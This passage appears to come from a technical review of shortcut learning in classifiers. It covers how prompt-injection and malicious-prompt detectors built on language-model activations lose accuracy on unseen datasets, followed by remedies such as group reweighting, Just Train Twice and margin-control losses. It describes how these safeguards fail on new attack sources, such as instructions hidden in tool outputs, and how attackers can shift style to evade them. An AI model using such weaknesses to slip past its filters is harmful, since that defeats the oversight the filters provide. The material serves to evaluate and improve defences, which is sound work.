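| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the chance that a random harmless prompt scores higher than a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8% when the test datasets were left out of training. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B did no better under the same condition, at 9.0% (an AUC of 0.910).

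Six of the datasets had official test sets, which allow a comparison by source. These are the accuracies with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset | Malicious share | Dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

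Enron consists of harmless business emails, so every error on it is a false positive. The false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the classifier had not trained on Enron emails. Mosscap contains only attempts to extract a password, and recall on it fell from 99.5% to 79.4%. The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little.

One likely cause of the accuracy gap is the make-up of the benchmark. Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can therefore label prompts from those 11 correctly by identifying their source, without detecting an attack. Sources were easy to identify, since a separate classifier determined the dataset from the activations with 89.1% accuracy. However, single-label datasets do not explain the whole gap, which still averaged 12.5 points on five datasets with a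 more even mix of labels.

Recall also varied between language models and between datasets in ways that nobody could have predicted from cross-validation. When Fomin trained without InjecAgent, a dataset of instructions hidden in tool outputs, the classifier built on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of its attacks, while the one built on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none. Recall with the same language model was 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, which are both datasets of harmful requests.

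### Which features depend on one dataset?

To look for shortcuts, Fomin trained another logistic regression on patterns from a sparse autoencoder. If *w*ⱼ is the weight on pattern *j* after training on all the datasets, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset *i* is left out, the retention score is

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ (*w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ)

A score near 1 means the weight hardly depends on any single dataset. If the weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when one dataset is missing, the score is 0.125. A negative score means the pattern switches from evidence for an attack to evidence against one, or the reverse.

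Fomin counted a pattern as a shortcut if its score was below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 patterns with the largest weights were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 of 50 in Gemma-3-27B (44%). The share depends heavily on the cut-off. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

Eight of the 14 shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B occurred about equally often in malicious and harmless prompts. The other six occurred much more often in one class, so comparing frequencies alone would have made them look like good features. One of the six kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out.

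A pattern can have a low score without being a shortcut. If only one dataset contains attacks through tool outputs, a pattern that correctly detects those attacks will also lose its weight when that dataset is removed. Logistic regression can also shift weight between patterns that often occur together, even if neither is a shortcut.

The evidence that these patterns cause the gap is weak, as Fomin acknowledges. Removing the 14 shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other patterns carried much of the same information. Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap, changing average accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset gave the worst result. It raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random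 directions barely changed average accuracy, so information about a prompt's source seems to overlap with information about whether it is an attack.

Some of the gap may have nothing to do with shortcuts, because leaving out a dataset can remove the only training examples of a particular kind of attack, and no classifier can be expected to detect every attack it has never seen. The AUC for left-out datasets also pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, which lowers it if their scores are on different scales. However, 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, had exact copies in another dataset, which makes the test easier than it should be. The result is best read as an estimate of performance on the next public dataset, not on real traffic or against an attacker who adapts.

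### Misinformation with a planted cue

Some of the largest losses occur when researchers plant a cue in the training data and then reverse its link to the label in testing. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite true and false texts from 16 misinformation datasets so that each text had one of two values of a cue, such as positive or negative sentiment. In training, one value went mostly with false texts and the other with true ones, and in testing they reversed the pairing. The table gives average accuracies.

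| Planted cue | BERT, trained | DeBERTa, trained | Llama 3, prompted | Mistral, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 80.2% | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 52.6% | 51.9% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 56.4% | 54.3% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 6.4% | 56.9% | 54.3% |
| Young or old author | 73.4% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 54.5% |

An accuracy of 7% is far below chance, which means that the detector followed the cue almost every time, even when the content pointed to the other label. The author's age serves as a control. Human judges could hardly tell which age the language model had tried to imitate, so a detector had little to learn, and accuracy fell only slightly.

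This experiment kept BERT and DeBERTa fixed and trained only a small network on top of them, so full fine-tuning might give different figures. The prompted models had little accuracy to lose because they were barely better than guessing, although Wan and colleagues describe them as robust. A prompted model that never sees the training set cannot learn cues from it, but this helps only if the model can do the task.

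Cues already in the datasets gave less consistent results. When Wan and colleagues selected training and test examples with opposite links between sentiment and truth, DeBERTa's accuracy on Pheme, a collection of rumours from Twitter, was 31.0%, compared with 89.7% when it was trained on a random set of the same size. On some other datasets, accuracy stayed the same or rose.

### Long articles and short ones

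A classifier can rely on a cue as simple as length. In Ax-to-Grind, a collection of Urdu news, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, on this collection and measured a macro-F1 of 0.929 on held-out articles. The model then labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 articles in another Urdu collection as fake, although only half of that collection was fake. Its real and fake articles both average 160 to 170 words. The text detectors failed in a similar way, giving every document the same label once the formatting cue was gone.

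The paper reports a macro-F1 of 0.005 for this test, but the published counts imply that 0.005 is the F1 for the real class alone and that the macro-F1 is about 0.34. Whichever figure is correct, the classifier did little better than chance on the new collection, with an accuracy of 50.1%.

Length is a plausible explanation, but Haroon did not confirm it. Cutting every article to 50 words before training lowered macro-F1 within Ax-to-Grind only from 0.929 to 0.922. The cut does not fully remove the length cue, because many real articles are shorter than 50 words. The result also leaves open whether a model trained on the shortened articles would do better on the other collection. A more direct test would be to shorten the new articles to 35 words and check whether the original model then called them real.

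Models trained on either of two English fake-news collections scored at least 0.986 on held-out articles from the same collection, but their accuracy on the other collection was about 50%. In one of the collections, every real article came from the news agency Reuters, so a model could learn to recognise the publisher. A simple word-frequency classifier scored 1.000 on that collection.

A sarcasm classifier trained on forum posts had a macro-F1 of 0.788 on new posts and 0.642 on tweets, a loss of 0.146. But a model trained on tweets reached only 0.688 on them, so most of the apparent loss came from tweets being harder to classify. The transferred classifier scored 0.046 lower than the model trained on tweets. Haroon reports a collapse when transferring from tweets to forum posts in one part of the paper but says in another that a technical error prevented the run, so that result is not usable.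 Text length would be unlikely to explain a collapse anyway, because sarcastic and sincere tweets in the training data have the same average length.

### When accuracy on familiar data is a good guide

These tests were all designed to expose failures, and many ordinary changes in data are less harmful. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared large numbers of image classifiers on newly collected versions of standard datasets, satellite images from other years and regions, and wildlife photographs from new cameras. Classifiers that were more accurate on familiar data were usually more accurate on the new data too, and the relationship was close to a straight line when accuracy was plotted on a suitably transformed scale. Accuracy still fell, but the ranking of the classifiers mostly stayed the same. The relationship was much weaker for some artificial distortions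 and for tissue images from a new hospital.

A simple model shows when to expect each result. Suppose a core feature is right 85% of the time everywhere, while a shortcut is right 95% of the time on familiar data and 50% on new data. If a classifier follows the shortcut on a random share *t* of inputs and the core feature on the rest, its accuracy is

familiar data: 85% + 10*t* points

new data: 85% − 35*t* points

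If classifiers differ mainly in how well they use the core feature, those that use it better do better on both familiar and new data. But if they differ mainly in how much they rely on the shortcut (*t*), a classifier loses 3.5 points on new data for each point it gains on familiar data, so choosing the one with the best ordinary test score means choosing the one that relies most on the shortcut.

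Later work found both patterns in real data. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Lin and colleagues reported several datasets on which higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on new data. They argued that earlier studies could miss this because of how they selected models.

Accuracy on familiar data can also be almost useless for predicting accuracy on new data. Ravuru and Srivastava report that BERT's accuracy was 84.6% on MNLI, with a spread of 0.2 points, but 9.5% on the HANS pairs with reversed word overlap, with a spread of 9.8 points. In Fomin's comparison, Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest AUC of the four models in cross-validation but the second-highest when datasets were left out of training. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but when every score is above 0.99, small differences between them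 are weak evidence about performance on new data.

Accuracy on familiar data is therefore a reasonable way to rank classifiers when the new data were collected in a similar way and the links between features and labels stay roughly the same. The ranking is unreliable when a strong cue depends on how someone collected the data, as line breaks did in the detection benchmarks.

### When a shortcut stays stable

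Removing a shortcut can also lower accuracy. In the simple model, the core feature alone gives 85% accuracy, so a classifier that follows the shortcut does better as long as the shortcut is right more than 85% of the time on new data. If the shortcut is right 95% of the time, the advantage is ten points. Following it would give higher overall accuracy even if it were reversed at some places, and so right only 5% of the time there, provided those places supplied less than one-ninth of the cases. But the overall figure would not show that the classifier was wrong 95% of the time for users at those places.

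When Wan and colleagues planted cues in a dataset of tweets about vaccines, DeBERTa's accuracy approached 100% as the obvious cues came to match the label in nearly every case.

A cue can be stronger in new data than in the training data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes a version of the SNLI task in which language models, instead of crowd workers, wrote the second sentence of each pair. A BERT classifier trained on the crowd workers' data saw only the second sentences, without the first sentences it would need to do the task properly. It scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on the sentences GPT-4 wrote, apparently because GPT-4 had reproduced the crowd workers' habits more consistently.

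Whether it is safe to rely on a stable cue depends on what keeps it stable. If a cue is linked to the label by a physical process or a uniform medical routine, the link may last for years, and an operator can check it by regularly labelling a sample of new cases. But people who write misinformation or malicious prompts have a reason to change their tone, length or formatting, and can do so easily. If a detector relies on those cues, a high score on past examples is weak evidence of how long it will keep working.

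## What reduces the reliance, and at what cost?

A developer can try to make a classifier rely less on a shortcut whose link to the label may not last. Remedies change the training data, the example weights, the last layer, the loss, the attributions or parts of the trained network. They differ mainly in what the developer has to know about the shortcut beforehand, and many lower accuracy on data similar to the training data.

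### Removing or balancing the cue

The most direct remedy is to delete the cue from every input, as Voznyuk and Grabovoy did when they converted all documents to one plain format. This works only if a program can find and remove the cue without changing the content.

If the cue can't be removed, the developer can balance it so that it no longer predicts the label. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds with the same number of pictures but different shares of mismatched backgrounds. The table shows the accuracy for each group.

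| Mismatched share in training | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced) | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

Moving from 5% to full balance raised accuracy on waterbirds on land by 38 points but lowered accuracy on waterbirds on water by 8 points, because the background no longer helped identify them.

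Balancing an existing dataset usually means discarding most of it. Waterbirds has only 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land, so making its four groups equal would leave 224 of its 4,795 pictures. Puli and colleagues warn that networks overfit more easily on such small subsets. The loss of data may matter less for a pretrained network. Fazla and Hashemi trained one on a random tenth of Waterbirds, chosen to balance the groups, and reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.7%, compared with 81.2% when training on all the pictures with equal weight for the two classes. Average accuracy was lower with the balanced tenth, at 93.7% compared with 98.0%.

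A developer can also add counterfactual examples, which are copies of training examples with one feature changed. If the shortcut feature changes and the label stays the same, the copy is evidence against the shortcut. In a set of 100 examples where the shortcut is right 95 times, adding a copy of every example with the shortcut reversed makes it right in 100 of 200. This requires knowing which feature to edit and being able to edit it without changing anything else. Such matched examples reduced false alarms in the prompt-injection probes of Kale and Vishwanath. But edits that reverse the label can backfire, for example by leading a hate speech classifier to rely on identity terms.

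### Giving each group equal weight

Reweighting keeps every example but makes the minority examples count for more. With the same 95 majority and 5 minority examples, a rule that uses only the shortcut has a margin of *m* on each majority example and −*m* on each minority example, so the losses are log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) and log(1 + eᵐ) respectively.

| Margin *m* | Majority loss | Minority loss | Average over examples | Average over the two groups |
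|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the shortcut) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.363 | 0.813 |
| 2.94 | 0.051 | 2.996 | 0.199 | 1.524 |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over examples, which is lowest at *m* = 2.94. Weighting the groups equally makes each minority example count 19 times as much as a majority one. With this weighting, the rule with *m* = 2.94 has a loss of 1.524, more than twice the loss from guessing, and it is best to ignore the shortcut. A core feature that is right for all 100 examples can still bring the average loss close to zero with or without the weighting.

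Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) concentrates on the group with the highest loss. It chooses the network's weights θ to minimise

max over groups *g* of (1/*n*_g) Σ loss(*x*, *y*; θ)

where the sum covers the *n*_g training examples in group *g*. The developer therefore needs a group label for every training example. Sagawa and colleagues compared it with ordinary training in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

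| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO, trained to the end | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% | 93.2% / 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% | 91.8% / 88.3% |
| MNLI | 82.5% / 65.7% | 82.0% / 66.4% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

On CelebA, group DRO did not help until the researchers stopped training early. A large network can fit every training example, including the minority ones, so the loss of every group approaches zero and the method has almost nothing left to improve. The logistic loss also weakens reweighting. At a large margin m, the loss is close to e⁻ᵐ, so multiplying it by 19 has the same effect as lowering the margin by log 19, or about 2.9. That fixed difference matters less as all the margins grow. Puli and colleagues also note that weighting leads to the same maximum-margin solution as ordinary training, whereas discarding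 examples can change it.

Stopping training early or penalising large weights much more heavily prevents the network from fitting every training example. With a penalty 10,000 times the usual one, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy in the worst group on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy was 96.6%, 0.7 points below ordinary training. Increasing the penalty did not help BERT on MNLI.

Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO lowers average accuracy by 1 to 3 points, but they compare early-stopped group DRO with ordinary training stopped equally early. Compared with ordinary training run to the end, early-stopped group DRO lowers average accuracy by 4.1 points on Waterbirds, 3.0 on CelebA and 1.1 on MNLI.

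### Finding the minority examples without group labels

Labelling the shortcut in every training example is expensive. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a first network's mistakes as a substitute:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but only for a limited number of passes.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Repeat each of these examples λ times in the training data.
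4. Train a new network on the result.

If the first network has learned only the shortcut in the 95-and-5 example, it gets exactly the five minority examples wrong. Setting λ to 19 then gives the two groups equal weight without anyone labelling them.

Across four datasets, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy by 16.2 points on average and lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. It closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and group DRO. It also did substantially better than a method that keeps recalculating which examples have the highest loss.

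The method depends on stopping the first network's training at the right time. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that the first stage can fail by overfitting. Once the network has memorised the minority examples, it no longer misclassifies them, so the second stage has none to repeat. Wrongly labelled examples are another risk, because the first network's predictions will tend to differ from their labels, and the second stage will then emphasise the labelling errors.

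Liu and colleagues used group labels in a small validation set to choose the stopping time and λ. Puli and colleagues later tested the method without those labels, choosing settings by accuracy averaged over the classes. Its worst-group accuracy was then lower than that of ordinary training on two of three datasets, CelebA (53.3% vs. 57.5%) and CivilComments (53.4% vs. 60.7%).

Fazla and Hashemi's method, from 2026, needs no group labels even for validation. It also starts with a deliberately biased network, but uses it to choose a small training set:

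1. Train a first network while giving more weight to the examples it finds easiest, which exaggerates its reliance on the shortcut.
2. Train a second network with the logarithm of the first one's predicted probabilities added to its outputs. Since the first network already accounts for the shortcut, the second has to learn what is missing.
3. Average each example's loss over training, separately for the two networks. The first average measures how hard the example is for the shortcut, and the second how hard it is for the core feature.
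4. Select the examples that are hard for the shortcut, then fill any remaining places from the others according to the second score.
5. Train an ordinary network on the selected examples.

They compared a selected tenth of the data with the full training set, using equal class weights in both cases. Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | All the data | Selected tenth |
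|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.0% / 81.2% | 92.8% / 91.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 76.0% / 56.6% | 91.8% / 83.4% |
| MetaShift | 87.3% / 73.2% | 85.0% / 79.4% |
| UrbanCars-B | 83.3% / 66.0% | 86.9% / 84.3% |

The developer saves time on the final training run but has to train two other networks on the full data first. The method also depends on the shortcut being easier to learn than the core feature. If the core feature is easier, the first network will learn that instead, and the selection will favour the wrong examples.

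### Retraining the last layer

A classifier may have learned the core feature and still give it too little weight. For this case, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed deep feature reweighting in 2022. The developer freezes all the earlier layers and fits a new last layer by logistic regression on group-balanced held-out data. This takes little compute, and only the held-out data need group labels.

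Retraining the last layer works only if the frozen part of the network already represents the core feature. The last layer computes a weighted sum of activations, Σ *w*ⱼ*h*ⱼ. If one activation contains the core feature plus the shortcut and another contains the shortcut alone, subtracting the second from the first leaves the core feature. If no activation contains the core feature, no choice of weights can recover it. The network that Le and colleagues trained without any mismatched backgrounds still classified 34% of landbirds on water correctly. A classifier that followed only the background would have got almost all of them wrong, so this one had learned something about birds.

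Le and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs. In ISIC, nearly half of the benign lesions have a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers therefore inserted patches beside malignant lesions to create the missing group. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Network and dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
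| ResNet-18, ISIC | 37% | 71% |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | 46% | 82% |
| Vision transformer, ISIC | 16% | 76% |
| Vision transformer, Waterbirds | 66% | 86% |

With ResNet-18, average accuracy fell from 85% to 79% on ISIC and rose from 83% to 87% on Waterbirds. But half of each class in the Waterbirds test set has a mismatched background, compared with 5% of the training pictures, so the remedy could still lower accuracy on pictures like the training data.

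They also checked whether the retrained layer had stopped using neurons that respond to the shortcut. For each neuron, they made a heatmap with Grad-CAM and calculated the share of the highlighted area that fell on the shortcut. In the ISIC network, retraining set 80% of the last layer's weights to zero, but the average share among the remaining neurons only fell from 0.40 to 0.39. On Waterbirds it fell from 0.45 to 0.42. The method apparently recombines neurons, as in the subtraction above, instead of removing the ones that carry the shortcut. Heatmaps can highlight an area for other reasons, so the shares are only a rough measure. Still, if shortcut information remains in the network, later fine-tuning could bring it back into use.

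### Changing the loss

Other remedies address the causes that the theories of training identify. To counter the starvation of weaker features, *Gradient Starvation* proposes spectral decoupling, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. For an example with margin *m*, the loss becomes

log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + (λ/2)*m*²

The ordinary loss keeps falling as the margin grows, but this loss has a minimum, at a margin of about 1.6 when λ = 0.1. If the shortcut pushes the majority examples past that margin, their gradients start to reduce the shortcut's weight.

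The mathematical argument concerns each example's pull on the weights, α = 1/(1 + eᵐ). Under the usual weight penalty, the equation for how one example's α changes includes the α of every other example, so a strong feature can suppress a weak one. Under the new penalty it becomes

dα/d*t* = η[log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ]

where η is the learning rate. No other example appears in the equation, so the features no longer compete. The derivation uses the neural tangent kernel approximation.

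On CelebA, spectral decoupling raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2% and lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The researchers used a variant with separate settings to tune for each class, four in total. On Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label is reversed in the test data, test accuracy rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, while training accuracy fell from 91.1% to 70.0%. The network had still learned the colour, since its predictions on blank coloured images followed the colour as often as the ordinary network's did. But those predictions were less confident, so the shape of the digit could outweigh the colour. The researchers tuned all the methods in this experiment on the test data. The result is therefore evidence that the penalty can change which feature decides the prediction, but it doesn't show that a developer could find the right setting without such data.

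Puli and colleagues explain the same penalty differently, as replacing the preference for maximum margins with one for equal margins. They prove that in their linear task, when there are fewer inputs than training examples, any classifier with equal margins uses only the core feature. Equal margins impose one equation per example, so 1,000 examples give 1,000 equations for 300 weights. Using the core feature alone satisfies them all, and the random noise rules out any other solution. With more weights than examples, other solutions exist and the guarantee no longer holds.

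They call losses that encourage equal margins "margin control". Spectral decoupling is one, and they add three more:

| Loss | Formula | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|
| σ-damp | log(1 + e^(−*m*(1 − σ(*m*/*T*)))) | *m* ≈ 1.28*T* |
| σ-stitch | log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) up to *m* = *u*, then log(1 + e^(−(2*u* − *m*))) | *m* = *u* |
| marg-log | log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) + λ log(1 + *m*²) | a point that depends on λ |

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the developer chooses *T*, *u* or λ. (The paper puts the minimum of σ-damp at 0.278*T*, which is the value of the damped margin there, not the margin itself.)

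The next table gives worst-group accuracy on three datasets. In each cell, the first figure comes from settings chosen with group labels in the validation data, and the second from settings chosen without them.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
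| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| σ-damp | 79.4% / 70.8% | 78.6% / 74.8% | 69.6% / 65.6% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |
| marg-log | 82.8% / 74.2% | 78.2% / 77.9% | 68.4% / 66.8% |

Each figure averages only two training runs, so the ranking of the four losses is uncertain. Their advantage over ordinary training without group labels is more consistent, and they take no longer per pass through the data. On CelebA, a pass took about 20 minutes with either ordinary training or margin control, and 80 minutes with Just Train Twice.

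Margin control suits tasks in which the core feature determines the label, as hair colour does in CelebA. If many labels are wrong or the core feature is often ambiguous, the network would have to memorise those examples to achieve equal margins.

### Penalising attributions

A developer who knows which part of an input is irrelevant can penalise the classifier for responding to it. In 2017, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a loss called "right for the right reasons":

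loss + λ Σᵢ (*M*ᵢ · ∂*f*(*x*)/∂*x*ᵢ)² + β Σ θ²

The mask *M*ᵢ is 1 for an irrelevant feature and 0 for a relevant one, so the middle term penalises the gradient with respect to irrelevant features. The last term is an ordinary penalty on large weights.

A feature can matter even where its gradient is zero, so a network could satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, therefore penalise the largest gradient anywhere in a region around the example:

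loss + λ max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖*M* ⊙ ∇*f*(*x* + *M* ⊙ ξ)‖

The symbol ⊙ means feature-by-feature multiplication, so the change ξ affects only the irrelevant features. Finding the exact maximum takes too much computation for a large network. One version of the method tries random changes, another searches for the worst change step by step, and a third calculates an upper bound by tracking the range of values each layer could produce.

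The table compares them on ISIC and a dataset of plant photographs. Each cell gives accuracy averaged equally over the groups, followed by worst-group accuracy.

| Training | ISIC | Plants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.0% / 51.7% | 70.8% / 52.5% |
| Gradient penalty (Ross and colleagues) | 72.5% / 63.0% | 74.5% / 64.8% |
| Random changes | 87.3% / 78.2% | 67.2% / 66.5% |
| Step-by-step search | 85.7% / 66.7% | 79.6% / 79.2% |
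| Upper bound | 85.4% / 71.5% | 82.7% / 82.3% |

The older penalty lowered average accuracy on ISIC by almost ten points. Ghitu and colleagues found that it made the network insensitive to the relevant features as well. Their own versions avoided this loss, but the random version's results on plants varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 points in the worst group. They report that masks for a fifth of the training examples were enough to suppress the shortcut. A developer still has to draw those masks, which is practical for a patch beside a lesion but not for blur or writing style.

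Attribution-guided masking tries to do without masks. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, compute gradient times input for each word during training, using RoBERTa's last hidden layer. They flag the quarter of the words with the largest attributions and minimise

loss + λ₁ · (average of *a*ᵢ² over flagged words) + λ₂ · ‖*z* − *z*′‖²

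where *a*ᵢ is a word's attribution. The last term uses a counterfactual text, in which a language model has replaced the flagged words. It penalises the distance between the network's internal summaries of the original text, *z*, and the altered one, *z*′.

One study trained classifiers on three of four collections (film reviews, product reviews, hotel reviews and tweets) and tested them on the fourth. Tweets were the hardest, with an F1 of 0.950 on the training sources and 0.706 on the tweets, a gap of 0.244. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a rule that works equally well in every training source, had a gap of 0.238, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out the counterfactual term did not change the gap on tweets, but flagging random words increased it to 0.261. Training took two to three times as long as usual.

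It's hard to say how much the method improved on ordinary training, because the ordinary RoBERTa models in the comparison were each trained on one collection instead of three. The method also cannot distinguish a shortcut from a core feature. For example, "terrible" may well be among the most important quarter of the words in a bad review, and the loss then penalises reliance on it too.

Harkare and colleagues first hoped to use attributions to predict which transfers would fail. They measured the change in average attributions between two collections in three ways. Across 12 pairs of collections, these measures had correlations of 0.21, 0.007 and 0.04 with the performance gap. One measure used only words that appear in both collections, which excluded the collection-specific words most likely to cause the failures.

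### Removing parts of the network or the input

If a shortcut depends on a few components of a model, a developer can disable them without retraining. Eshuijs and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by disabling attention heads in GPT-2. However, they found the right heads by comparing runs with and without misleading names, which they could do because they had planted the names themselves.

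Shortcuts in images may be harder to isolate. In a vision transformer trained on ISIC, Le and colleagues found heads that linked parts of the lesion to the coloured patch, so disabling these heads might also remove useful information, though they did not test this. When they disconnected the last-layer neurons in ResNet-18 whose heatmaps lay mostly on the patch, worst-group accuracy rose only from 37% to 40%. PruSC, a method that learns which connections to remove throughout the network, raised it to 73% and removed 48% of the neurons.

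In another experiment, they searched for a smaller network inside the trained one, using data that contained no benign lesions with patches. Patches had little effect on the smaller network's decisions, but accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to about 49%, because some of the removed connections had also helped to recognise malignancy.

In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) leave the vision transformer intact and remove some of the small image squares it processes.

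1. Sort held-out images into two clusters by the network's internal activations.
2. In the 20 most typical images of each cluster, find the squares that differ most from those in the other cluster.
3. Have a language model that can read images describe these squares.
4. Decide which cluster reflects a shortcut. A person can do this from the descriptions, or a formula can select the cluster that consists mostly of one class and in which the network is confidently wrong about the other class.
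5. When a new image arrives, remove the squares that resemble the shortcut squares.

The researchers tested it on skin lesions with coloured bandages, knee X-rays with added letters, and photographs with Chinese watermarks. They used the formula in step 4, so no one had to name the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Skin lesions | Knee X-rays | Watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
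| Ordinary training | 51.7% | 37.3% | 69.0% |
| Last-layer retraining | 59.3% | 41.7% | 80.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 66.3% | 40.0% | 72.0% |
| Removing squares | 61.0% | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Removing squares and retraining the last layer | 74.7% | 81.7% | 87.0% |

Average accuracy over the groups rose in every dataset, by 1 to 4 points when the procedure only removed squares. The whole procedure took about a minute and a half on a laptop, compared with 8 to 48 minutes for Just Train Twice. Among images without the shortcut, it removed at least one square from 5% of skin images and 8.5% of photographs, so it occasionally deletes legitimate content.

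Last-layer retraining did much worse on skin lesions here than in Le and colleagues' tests. One likely reason is that the validation data were as unbalanced as the training data, so they included very few malignant lesions with bandages.

All three shortcuts were small objects in the picture. Removing squares is less suitable for a cue that covers the whole image, such as a scanner's texture.

### Why the gains often shrink

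Published gains usually rely on labels for the shortcut, at least in the validation data. In Puli and colleagues' tests on CelebA, using such labels to choose the learning rate, weight penalty and stopping time raised the worst-group accuracy of even ordinary training from 57.5% to 72.8%.

Gains are also hard to compare because studies start from different baselines. Before any remedy, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 60% for Sagawa and colleagues, about 70% for Puli and colleagues, and 81% for Fazla and Hashemi, who gave the classes equal weight. For vision transformers of the same design, Le and colleagues report 65% to 66%, while Kuhn and colleagues report more than 90% and dropped the dataset for that reason. A remedy that adds ten points to a poorly tuned network may do no better than proper tuning would.

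Labelling and balancing groups is much harder when a dataset contains several shortcuts, because each additional yes-or-no shortcut doubles the number of groups. If two shortcuts are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent within each class, both are wrong in only 0.25% of examples, or about 12 pictures in a dataset the size of Waterbirds.

Suppressing one shortcut can also strengthen another, because the first may have been reducing the pull towards the second. Suppose the 95-and-5 data contain a second shortcut that is right for 90% of the examples in each group. Once the first shortcut has reached its balance point, at a margin of 2.9, the total pull from all the examples is only 9.5, and the net pull towards the second shortcut is 0.8 times that, or 7.6. If the developer gives the two groups equal weight and the first shortcut drops out, the total pull returns to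 50 and the net pull towards the second shortcut rises to 40.

Kuhn and colleagues cite earlier evidence of this effect and ran into a similar problem on CelebA. Their method was supposed to find gender as the shortcut for hair colour, but the squares it selected showed clothing colours, jewellery and neckties. The seven remedies in Fomin's comparison of malicious-prompt classifiers may have failed partly for this reason, since the sources in that comparison differed in many ways.

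### What the remedies cost on familiar data

Some loss is unavoidable when the shortcut helps on familiar data. On CelebA, spectral decoupling lowered average accuracy by 3.0 points and raised accuracy in the worst group by 42.9 points. If that group is blond men and they make up 0.85% of the pictures, accuracy on everyone else fell from about 95.1% to 91.7%. Spectral decoupling would then raise overall accuracy only where blond men made up more than about 7% of the pictures. Below that share, the case for using it depends on whether errors concentrated in one group do more harm than the same number of errors spread over everyone.

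The drop in performance can be small when the core feature is strong, as in the 0.7-point loss for group DRO with a heavy weight penalty. Filters also face a trade-off between false positives and missed attacks. InjecGuard, for example, missed more attacks as its developers added more harmless sentences to its training data.

### Choosing a remedy

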